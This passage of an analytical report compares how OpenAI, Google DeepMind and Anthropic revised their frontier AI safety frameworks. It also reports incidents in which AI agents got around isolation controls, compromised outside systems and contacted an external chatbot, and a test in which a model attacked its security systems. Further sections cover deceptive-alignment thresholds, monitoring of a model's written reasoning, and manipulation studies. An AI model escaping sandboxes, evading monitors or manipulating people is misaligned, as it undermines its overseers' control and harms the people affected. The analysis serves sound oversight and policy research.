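Some of these codes are generous. The only reason OpenAI gives in the appendix for changing the tracked list is the word "accordingly", which refers to the new criteria. For the Research Categories, it wrote that it believed "additional work is needed now". Both count as arguments under the standard applied to Anthropic's one-clause reason for revising its weapons threshold. A stricter coder would put both under "no reason given".

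The criteria count as both tighter and looser because OpenAI must now track any capability that meets all five, and may leave out any that fails at least one. For the two entries marked unclear, OpenAI described its current practice without saying what that practice replaced.

The appendix and the announcement differ most usefully in how they describe the reports. OpenAI wrote in the appendix that it was establishing Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, as if both were new. In the announcement, it said that the Capabilities Report was the "Preparedness Scorecard" renamed. The change still counts as a tightening because the Safeguards Report adds a requirement to document how well the protections work.

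The announcement also gives a better reason for the change to testing, a sensible one that OpenAI left out of the appendix. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning had let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It would still use slower, expert-led studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

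### Four changes that "clarify"

OpenAI began four of the items with the word "Clarify". Three of them count as clarity or convenience, and the one about judging safeguards counts as an argument because OpenAI also criticised its old method in that item.

The word can hide a good deal. Under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", OpenAI wrote of its approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous model. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The main text shows that the approach is a permission for OpenAI to lower its own safeguards. The company may do so if it has rigorously confirmed that a competitor released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections, and only under these conditions:

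- OpenAI judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI was more direct in the announcement, where it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements. It gave its reason only in the main text, arguing that a competitor's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Anthropic used similar reasoning ten months later, when it concluded that it could not commit alone to the strongest safeguards. OpenAI's version is narrower because it depends on a release that has already happened rather than on a forecast of what competitors would do. It still loosens the commitment, which the word "clarify" does not convey.

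### Old practices dismissed in a phrase

OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This counts as uncited evidence from experience of running the policy, and it is the only reason in the appendix based on experience. It should be easy to support, since OpenAI would only need to show that no decision had ever depended on whether a model was low or medium, but OpenAI did not do so. In the announcement, it said only that it had "streamlined" the levels.

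OpenAI was harsher about its old way of checking safeguards, which was to rerun the capability tests on the protected model. It called this "flawed" but cited no study and did not describe the flaw. One likely problem is that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score low on a test made of them, even if a determined person could still get the answers with a good jailbreak.

Under the new approach, OpenAI lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure them and what result is good enough. Its suggested measures include the resources a red team needs to succeed and the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak. This looks like an improvement, and it doesn't need a study to justify it. But repeating a test produces a score that outsiders can compare with the earlier one. Now the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group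 of OpenAI leaders, has to judge from a collection of different measurements whether there is enough protection. The company also describes its listed safeguards and measures as illustrative. The entry is therefore marked as both tighter and looser.

The treatment of safety drills is the least convincing. OpenAI wrote that it would deprioritize them because it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming. But version 2 does not mention drills anywhere else, so OpenAI has removed them from the framework rather than deprioritized them. OpenAI also left this change out of the announcement.

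Unlike red-teaming, which tests whether a safeguard holds, a drill shows how quickly people act when one fails. OpenAI had a real test of this in September 2026, when an agent in training exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. Drills might not have shortened the delay, but they are a good way to find such delays before a real incident.

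### Why persuasion left the framework

The change that drew the most attention concerns the Tracked Categories, the areas in which OpenAI tests covered models and prepares safeguards before they cross a threshold. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
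- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

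Persuasion no longer qualified, nor did nuclear and radiological capabilities. The latter became a Research Category, an area for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical threshold.

Appendix A has only two links, both in the item about this change. One leads to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and the other to a report on misuse of its products. The links show where OpenAI now deals with persuasion, but neither supports the decision to move it. The Model Spec link is also outdated. It leads to the May 2024 edition, while the main text links to one from February 2025.

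OpenAI gave its reasons in a box in the main text. On nuclear weapons, it argued that much of the knowledge needed is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It did not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but the last point matches "measurable". A critic could respond that being unable to measure a risk is a poor reason to worry less about it. OpenAI partly anticipated this by keeping the area under research and promising to consult US national security officials.

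The reasoning on persuasion is thinner. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and it pointed to its definition of severe harm. The box links to OpenAI's research on emotional use of its products and on fairness in chatbots, to the misuse report and to state bills on labelling AI content. These links document work that OpenAI does or supports elsewhere, but none of them is evidence that persuasive AI could not cause severe harm.

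The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by the argument. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He quoted the first version's Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires, for example by manipulating people who control weapons or infrastructure. OpenAI's case would have been stronger if it had argued that such a model was unlikely, or that it had no good way to test for one.

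Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in their headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This went further than OpenAI's text, which had decided only that the framework was the wrong place to handle persuasion. But the practical effect is similar, because the framework no longer requires OpenAI to hold back a model for being too persuasive.

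### Looking for the testing, the experts and the field

In the announcement, OpenAI credited testing, experts and lessons from the field, but it did not connect them to any particular change, so readers have to look for the connections in the framework.

The closest link to testing is in the section on why OpenAI updated the document. The company wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This result cannot explain why OpenAI added safeguards, since on its own it suggests that they were not yet necessary. OpenAI added them because it forecast, rather than found in testing, that more dangerous systems would arrive soon. Astra showed sixteen months later that the forecast was right.

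No change can be traced to an outside expert. OpenAI mentioned external consultations and thanked external researchers, but did not name any of them or describe their advice.

OpenAI is more specific about other companies' work, which it cites in two footnotes. It wrote that its five criteria were "informed in part by" Meta's Frontier AI Framework. It also noted that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, which it linked. Anthropic had introduced its reports six months earlier.

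Readers can trace only these two items to a named outside document. They do not count as cited evidence, because another company's rule is a precedent, not an evaluation, incident, expert or study. Meta's use of similar criteria does not show that those criteria identify the right dangers. The appendix gives no reason for either item, but both footnotes appear beside general appeals to research and experience in the main text, so the two items move up to uncited evidence when the count includes that text.

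### The incident behind the next revision

In August 2026, OpenAI gave far more specific reasons for a revision it had not yet written. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly responsible was a research model similar in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI was not monitoring the research model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

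These details point to a gap in version 2. OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cybersecurity, not Critical. For a High model, version 2 requires security controls during development, but it requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only for large-scale internal deployment. If the research model was also at High, testing it in a research environment could fall outside that second requirement. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them where the model was running.

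If a revision closed this gap, outsiders could examine the reason for it, because OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

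The second reason was the evidence that Astra might be Critical. Astra had no part in the break-in, so this is a separate argument for revision. OpenAI supported its eventual verdict with several results:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
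- In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath.

This is good evidence that Astra met the existing threshold. It is less direct evidence that the threshold needs to change, because Critical is the highest level in version 2, so Astra and a much more dangerous successor would both be rated Critical.

OpenAI also built a test from the incident. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running at the time and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra tried in none. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, in a simulation, but it did report an incident, a test and a result. None of the 12 items in Appendix A has anything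 similar.

The break-in may not be the only reason for the eventual rewrite. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. A good change log would separate the changes made in response to the incident from those the company wanted anyway.

### Critical capability came first

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. It had not done so when it called Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, still using the version 2 threshold, and it released the model under the same framework two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

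OpenAI can fairly say that it broke no rule by missing this expectation, which was not a promise. The requirement for Critical models is harder to dismiss. Under the table of thresholds in version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes such controls only for High, and the expected update was the obvious place to add the missing standard.

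OpenAI set its new requirements in blog posts instead. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and delayed its largest run until 28 August. By the time it formally classified Astra as Critical, it had concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient.

One could argue that the system worked, because a dangerous capability led to a costly slowdown and stronger protections before release. One could also object that OpenAI kept developing a model it suspected of being Critical while it was still working out what Critical required. The objection seems closer to the purpose of the rule, though the rule's wording applies to models that have reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. Outsiders cannot check Astra against a Critical standard because the framework does not contain one.

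OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on "a framework to codify these practices". The practices concern safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November still uses the three Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels of version 2.

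A day later, OpenAI published the nearest thing to a revised framework, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The post describes the company's safeguards at each stage from training to release, but its title and headings don't present it as a new version. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release in response to the July incident. Models in research now train without an internet connection, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI must put both a model and its safeguards through a safety review before moving the model to the next stage.

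The same report shows that OpenAI can clearly connect a change to its cause. After the agent contacted the outside chatbot in September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added blocks at two independent layers. Changes like these would count as cited evidence if they were entries in a change log, but they came without a new version of the framework, so they are not included in OpenAI's count.

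### OpenAI's totals

All 12 entries come from Appendix A. The last column recounts the reasons with the announcement and the framework's main text included. In that recount, the two entries with no reason count as "uncited evidence" because of the footnotes, and the entries on testing and on other companies' models change from "clarity" to "argument".

| Reason | Entries in the log | Tighter | Looser | Both | Unchanged | Unclear | Entries with announcement and main text included |
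|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Argument | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Clarity or convenience | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No reason given | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **3** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **12** |

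## Google DeepMind: release posts and a list of versions

Google DeepMind records the history of its Frontier Safety Framework in three places. Its safety page lists the four versions and their dates, but not what changed. The company also published a blog post for each of versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, the first of which was *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The framework itself has a section on past updates, but until April 2026 the only edit described there was a repaired link.

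### The section on past updates

Google DeepMind's list of versions first appeared on the last page of version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), under the heading "Updates and changes". It gives the date of version 1.0 and lists one correction, dated 21 March 2025, for an incorrect link to Google's AI Principles. The correction is trivial, but it shows that the company edited the document, which is dated 4 February, after publishing it.

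Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) renamed the section "Past Updates and Changes" (section 5.3) and dropped the list of corrections. The new title is misleading, because the section contains only the dates of versions 2.0 and 1.0 and a link to each.

The section is still in version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and now works as a change log, with six bullet points describing what changed in that version. The entries for the three older versions still have only dates and links, so readers have to go to the release posts to find out what changed in them.

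### A new version announced inside an old post

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 in September 2025. On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added two short paragraphs about version 3.1 near the end of that post and marked the page as updated, rather than publishing a separate post.

The new passage has its own heading and date, so readers should be able to tell it from the original. But the page doesn't show whether the company edited anything else that day. Readers have to check that against older copies or quotations from third parties, which shouldn't be necessary. Longterm Wiki has a copy from 5 April 2026 with the same introduction as the current page, and the iTnews report *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the same description of the manipulation threshold. Those two passages therefore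 seem to be unchanged.

The arrangement also makes version 3.1 easy to miss. Its announcement appears on a page that has a September headline and still begins by presenting the third iteration as published "today". The added paragraphs cover the new tracked levels and the longer account of risk management, but not the higher security standard, which is arguably just as important.

### The 12 entries

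Six entries come from the posts for versions 2.0 and 3.0, and six from the log in version 3.1. "Both" again means tighter and looser.

| Version | Change | Reason | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | A recommended security level for each threshold | Uncited evidence | Tighter |
| | One procedure for safeguards on deployed models | Argument | Both |
| | Approach to deceptive alignment | Argument | Tighter |
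| 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Uncited evidence | Tighter |
| | Misalignment risks tied to AI research capabilities; internal use covered | Argument | Both |
| | "Sharpened" thresholds and risk assessment | Argument | Both |
| 3.1 | Tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | None | Tighter |
| | Misalignment merged with AI research risks, with a tracked level | None | Tighter |
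| | Security Level 2+ for misuse thresholds | Argument | Tighter |
| | More detail on risk management | Clarity or convenience | Both |
| | Description of internal governance | None | Unchanged |
| | Glossary | None | Unchanged |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that could review its response when a model approached a threshold. The "description" of governance added in version 3.1 is one paragraph that names no councils. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the paragraph omits who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

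### Changes planned since 2024

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described five levels of security for model weights but did not assign them to capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. It listed that task as future work, along with protection against AI that acts against people. Version 2.0 added both, so two of the three changes listed for that version had been planned publicly. Version 2.0 also included a list of future work, but version 3.0 does not, which is a pity because the list let readers see revisions coming.

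Google DeepMind wrote in its post for version 2.0, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), that it had "drawn on wider research" to set the security levels. The post doesn't name the research, but the framework cites the RAND report on model weights and adopts its scale. This entry therefore moves up to cited evidence if the framework's text is counted along with the post. The citation gives limited support, because RAND's scale describes how well a developer protects its weights, and Google DeepMind still had to judge how much protection each dangerous capability needs.

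The company uses "deceptive alignment" to mean the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. Version 2.0 has two thresholds for it. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out such behaviour. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second threshold when that monitoring no longer works, and the company offered only further research for this case. It added the thresholds and safeguards as a precaution, which was reasonable for a risk that nobody could yet measure. It did not know how likely such capabilities were to arise, but thought the field should prepare.

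The company gave a weaker reason for the new deployment procedure. In the post, it wrote that it believed all critical capabilities "warrant this thorough mitigation process", but it didn't explain why. In a more useful footnote to the framework, the company explained that it had taken the process from the second of its old deployment levels, and that the process "extends naturally" to risks that had called for the third.

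The third level had required high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous capability. In 2024 the company said that how to achieve this technically was an open research problem. Version 2.0 requires a safety case for a model at any misuse threshold, which the lower deployment level had not, but an internal body decides whether the case is adequate. A safety case could still have to show complete prevention, but version 2.0 drops the explicit standard, which was a strong reason not to release a model as long as nobody could meet it.

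### Sharper thresholds, and an alert that stopped

The post describes version 3.0 as a whole as an expansion. It tightened the framework by extending safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up or automate AI research. Flynn and colleagues argued that such models might act in undirected ways and that companies would probably build them into their own development work. But in the same version, the section on deceptive alignment went from "exploratory" to "illustrative only", and the company attached no rules for accepting risk to its thresholds.

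Under the heading about sharpening its risk assessment, the company wrote that it had redefined its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. This narrowly qualifies as an argument, like Anthropic's one-clause reason for revising its weapons threshold. The CBRN threshold shows what the sharpening involved:

- In version 2.0, a model reached it by significantly assisting an actor with few resources, leading to a substantial increase in that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.
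- In version 3.0, the model must help actors with low to medium resources in a way that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

The new threshold covers more actors but requires an estimate of real-world harm as well as a judgement about ability. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the revised framework, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning experiments. It showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting.

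The company explained that version 3.0 was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and that its assessments no longer focused mainly on capability in isolation. This reason is better than the one in the post and may well be right, since a model can score well on biology questions without being much use to an attacker in a laboratory. But the thresholds and assessment methods changed together, so an outsider cannot tell how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared under the old framework. The company kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution, so the missing alert did not reduce the release's protection.

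### The research behind the manipulation threshold

One entry adds a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. In the post, the company wrote that the addition "builds on and operationalizes" its research on how generative AI manipulates people, but it gave no title or authors. Two months later, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, it cited *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) as the basis for its risk modelling.

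The conceptual paper by El-Sayed and colleagues separates rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken a person's ability to decide. It lists eight kinds of harm, from economic to political, and the psychological mechanisms that can lead to them. The paper gives Google DeepMind a vocabulary and a list of things to test, but its definitions do not help to decide how much manipulation a model must be capable of before the harm becomes severe.

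The threshold also departs from the paper's main emphasis. El-Sayed and colleagues objected that existing approaches prioritized the outcomes of persuasion over harm in the process, such as the loss of a person's autonomy. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that its framework focuses on outcomes because it is built around capabilities. That focus makes sense for a document about severe harm, but it means the paper is least useful on outcomes, the threshold's main concern.

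The experimental evidence was published in March 2026, six months after the threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. An early account of the results had appeared with the model's release in November 2025.

Participants gave an initial view on a public policy or on which of two investment funds or food supplements to choose. About a third then read cards with arguments slanted towards one side. The others talked with the model for at least five turns, and it had a hidden goal of persuading them. Researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants, and gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive for the rest. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example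 by donating part of a bonus payment to what they believed was a real non-profit.

In many comparisons, the model changed people's views and choices more than the cards did. It was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two countries.

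These are large, careful studies, but they do not show where severe harm begins:

- The measure of success counts any change of mind, including one caused by a good argument. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics when researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they did not, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants. Ordinary persuasion, or simply having a conversation, may explain much of the result.
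- Some tactics seemed to backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt went with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups went with more. A model that manipulates more often is therefore not necessarily more dangerous.
- The stakes were small, as research ethics requires. A change in how someone would invest a hypothetical $1,000 is a long way from large-scale harm, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies.

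King (2026) also cautioned in the company's announcement of the studies, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

The research supports tracking manipulation and shows one way to measure part of it, but it does not support a threshold at this particular level. The company comes close to admitting this in the framework, where it labels the threshold exploratory and describes research on severe manipulation risk as "nascent". The entry still moves up to the "cited evidence" category when the Gemini 3 Pro report is included, because readers can look up the paper, but that label makes the case for the threshold look stronger than it is.

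OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework five months earlier. The two companies drew opposite conclusions about closely related risks, and neither published evidence that could have shown which was right. The 2026 studies weaken one possible defence of OpenAI's decision, that nobody can measure such influence, but they leave open the harder question of how severe the risk is.

### Tracked levels

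Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are "significant" but not "severe". The log gives no reason for them, but in the passage added to the post, the company explained that they would help it spot less extreme risks sooner, which counts as an argument. The idea is sensible, but the GovAI reviewer noted that the tracked level for CBRN is defined almost identically to the critical level above it, and that the company doesn't explain how it distinguishes significant harm from severe harm.

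The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. Its definition is almost word for word the first deceptive alignment threshold from version 2.0. Over 14 months, Google DeepMind changed the status of that definition from exploratory to illustrative to a working threshold, with periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it. The company did not explain the last change, though it had relevant research. Its Gemini 3 Pro report described 16 tests of stealth and situational awareness and a published argument that models would need both to sabotage a company's work.

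The company also did not explain why it merged misalignment with AI research risks. The reviewer could only guess that it did so because the two involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. The reason in the post applies only to the tracked level, but under the counting rules that is enough to raise the whole entry to the "argument" category.

### A reason for a rule and a reason for a change

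Google DeepMind gives more reasons in its framework than these codes suggest. It lists a recommended security level and a short rationale beside each critical threshold. These rationales explain why a level of protection suits a danger, but to justify a change, the company also has to explain what was wrong with the old level or what has happened since it was set.

Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds from Security Level 2 in version 3.0 (September) to Security Level 2+ in version 3.1 (April), but barely changed its rationales. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as dedicated insider risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. For cyber, the company used the same text to justify both levels, arguing that the benefits of higher security probably do not outweigh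 the harm to innovation.

The rationale for CBRN fits the new level even less well. The company wrote in both versions that the people most likely to benefit from the model were unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of "OC3 groups". RAND's OC3 category covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, much the same attackers that Level 2+ is meant to stop. This rationale can explain why the company did not go as far as Level 3, but it gives no reason to go beyond Level 2.

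The company gave its only reason for the increase in the log, where it wrote that the new level was meant "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". This barely counts as an argument because it names a threat, but the company did not explain why that threat called for more protection in April than in September. The reviewer suggested one possible explanation, that people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. Anthropic had at least argued for its change when it excluded more insiders from its own standard eleven months earlier.

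By contrast, the rationale for the threshold on models that speed up AI research changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0, but the recommended level stayed at 3. The company added the argument that the acceleration would come from whole systems of models and workflows, so stealing one model's weights would matter less. A reader who compared only the rationales would think that the company had reconsidered this level and kept the misuse levels the same.

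In another footnote to version 2.0, Google DeepMind noted that it had removed the Autonomy domain, which covered misuse of models that can act independently. It reasoned that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk and that, under its threat models, the rest required no special deployment safeguards. A critic can dispute this reasoning, but it does explain the removal. The change is not among the 12 entries because the post does not mention it and a footnote is not a change log.

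Version 3.1 made the reason for an earlier rule part of the rule itself. Version 3.0 required the company to reassess a new version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The stated reason was that such an improvement might undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. Under version 3.1, the company must reassess only if it also believes the improvement could materially undermine that case. This gives the company more discretion over when to reassess, but the log lists this change only as part of "more detail on our risk management process". The same revision also made the conditions for accepting a model that has reached a critical threshold firmer by removing the words "for example".

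### Google DeepMind's totals

None of the 12 entries cites evidence in the post or log it comes from. The last column also includes evidence from the framework's text, the passage added to the September post and the Gemini 3 Pro report. With these sources included, two entries have cited evidence.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind has no entries that loosen the framework without also tightening it. This does not make its revisions stricter, because four entries loosen one part of the framework while tightening another. The company described those changes as "more rigorous", "expanded", "sharpened" and "more detail", and neither the posts nor the log indicates that any commitment had become weaker.

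| Reason | Entries in the posts and log | Tighter | Looser | Both | Unchanged | Unclear | Entries with other documents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncited evidence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Argument | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Clarity or convenience | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No reason given | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
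| **Total** | **12** | **6** | **0** | **4** | **2** | **0** | **12** |

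## One threshold followed through its revisions

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its policy in October 2024 and changed it four times over the next 21 months. In November 2026, it announced that it had met the threshold. The threshold is a good test of the record because a reader should be able to follow the revisions and tell what each one changed and whether any affected the conclusion that the threshold had been met.

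The worry behind the threshold is that AI doing AI research could help build better AI, which would then do the research even faster. Anthropic calls this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can cause two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | AI could advance faster than Anthropic can assess new risks, and the threshold may give early warning of automated research in other fields |
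| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | None (link-only) |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI's contribution doubles the rate of progress | "Further discussion", and a better fit with the underlying intent |
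| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much | A problem case that came up in discussion |

### From a number to a judgement

The earliest wording was the most exact. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that "effective compute" had grown about 35 times a year from 2018 to 2024. It got this figure by multiplying a 4.2-fold yearly rise in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and an informally estimated threefold gain from improvements after the main training run. Two years at that pace come to 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The company also specified that the model to measure was the world's most capable, whoever had built it.

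The split in version 2.1 attached different safeguards to the two abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required ASL-3 security for a model that could replace a junior researcher, along with a documented case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. A model that could double the pace of progress needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by state-level adversaries. That difference may well explain the split, but Anthropic wrote in the log only that it had "disaggregated" the thresholds.

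Version 3.0 dropped the junior researcher threshold, along with the figures of 35 and 1,000. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced on the updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". This would be an understandable reason to look for a better threshold and is the most likely explanation for the change, but the log entry for version 3.0 does not mention it.

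The rewrite also moved the burden of proof. Under version 2.1, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Since February 2026, under version 3.0, the threshold has applied once Anthropic determines that a model has the ability, so a borderline model may no longer count as having crossed it. This change may matter more than any change to the numbers, and readers can find it only by comparing the two policies.

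### Two accounts of version 3.1

On the updates page, Anthropic explained that readers had found the wording of version 3.0 unclear. The reference to AI doubling the rate of progress could mean that overall capabilities improve twice as fast, which is what Anthropic intended, or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic wrote that neither of the two updates it described significantly changed the policy's substance.

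In the log, Anthropic also called the changes "mostly clarificatory" and not significant, but it added that the new definition "involves some substantive changes". The two accounts agree that the revision was small. Only someone who read the log would learn that the substance had changed at all, and neither account lists the substantive changes. A comparison with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) turns up at least four:

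- **The baseline.** Version 3.0 compared progress with a historical period. Version 3.1 compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe.
- **The cause.** It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.
- **Forecasts.** Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubled rate of progress. Version 3.0 asked what a model could do.
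- **Replacing staff.** Models also meet the threshold if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost.

The clarification about productivity also mattered. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and people. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra suggested that researchers might now need to work about ten times as fast.

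Cotra called this very uncertain, and the model behind it is simple. But if it is even roughly right, a threshold at twice the productivity would have been far easier to reach than one at twice the progress. The revision counts as looser because it rules out the productivity reading. But the staff test makes the threshold stricter, as the new baseline does in some cases, so marking the revision "both" would be at least as defensible.

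### The case that prompted version 3.4

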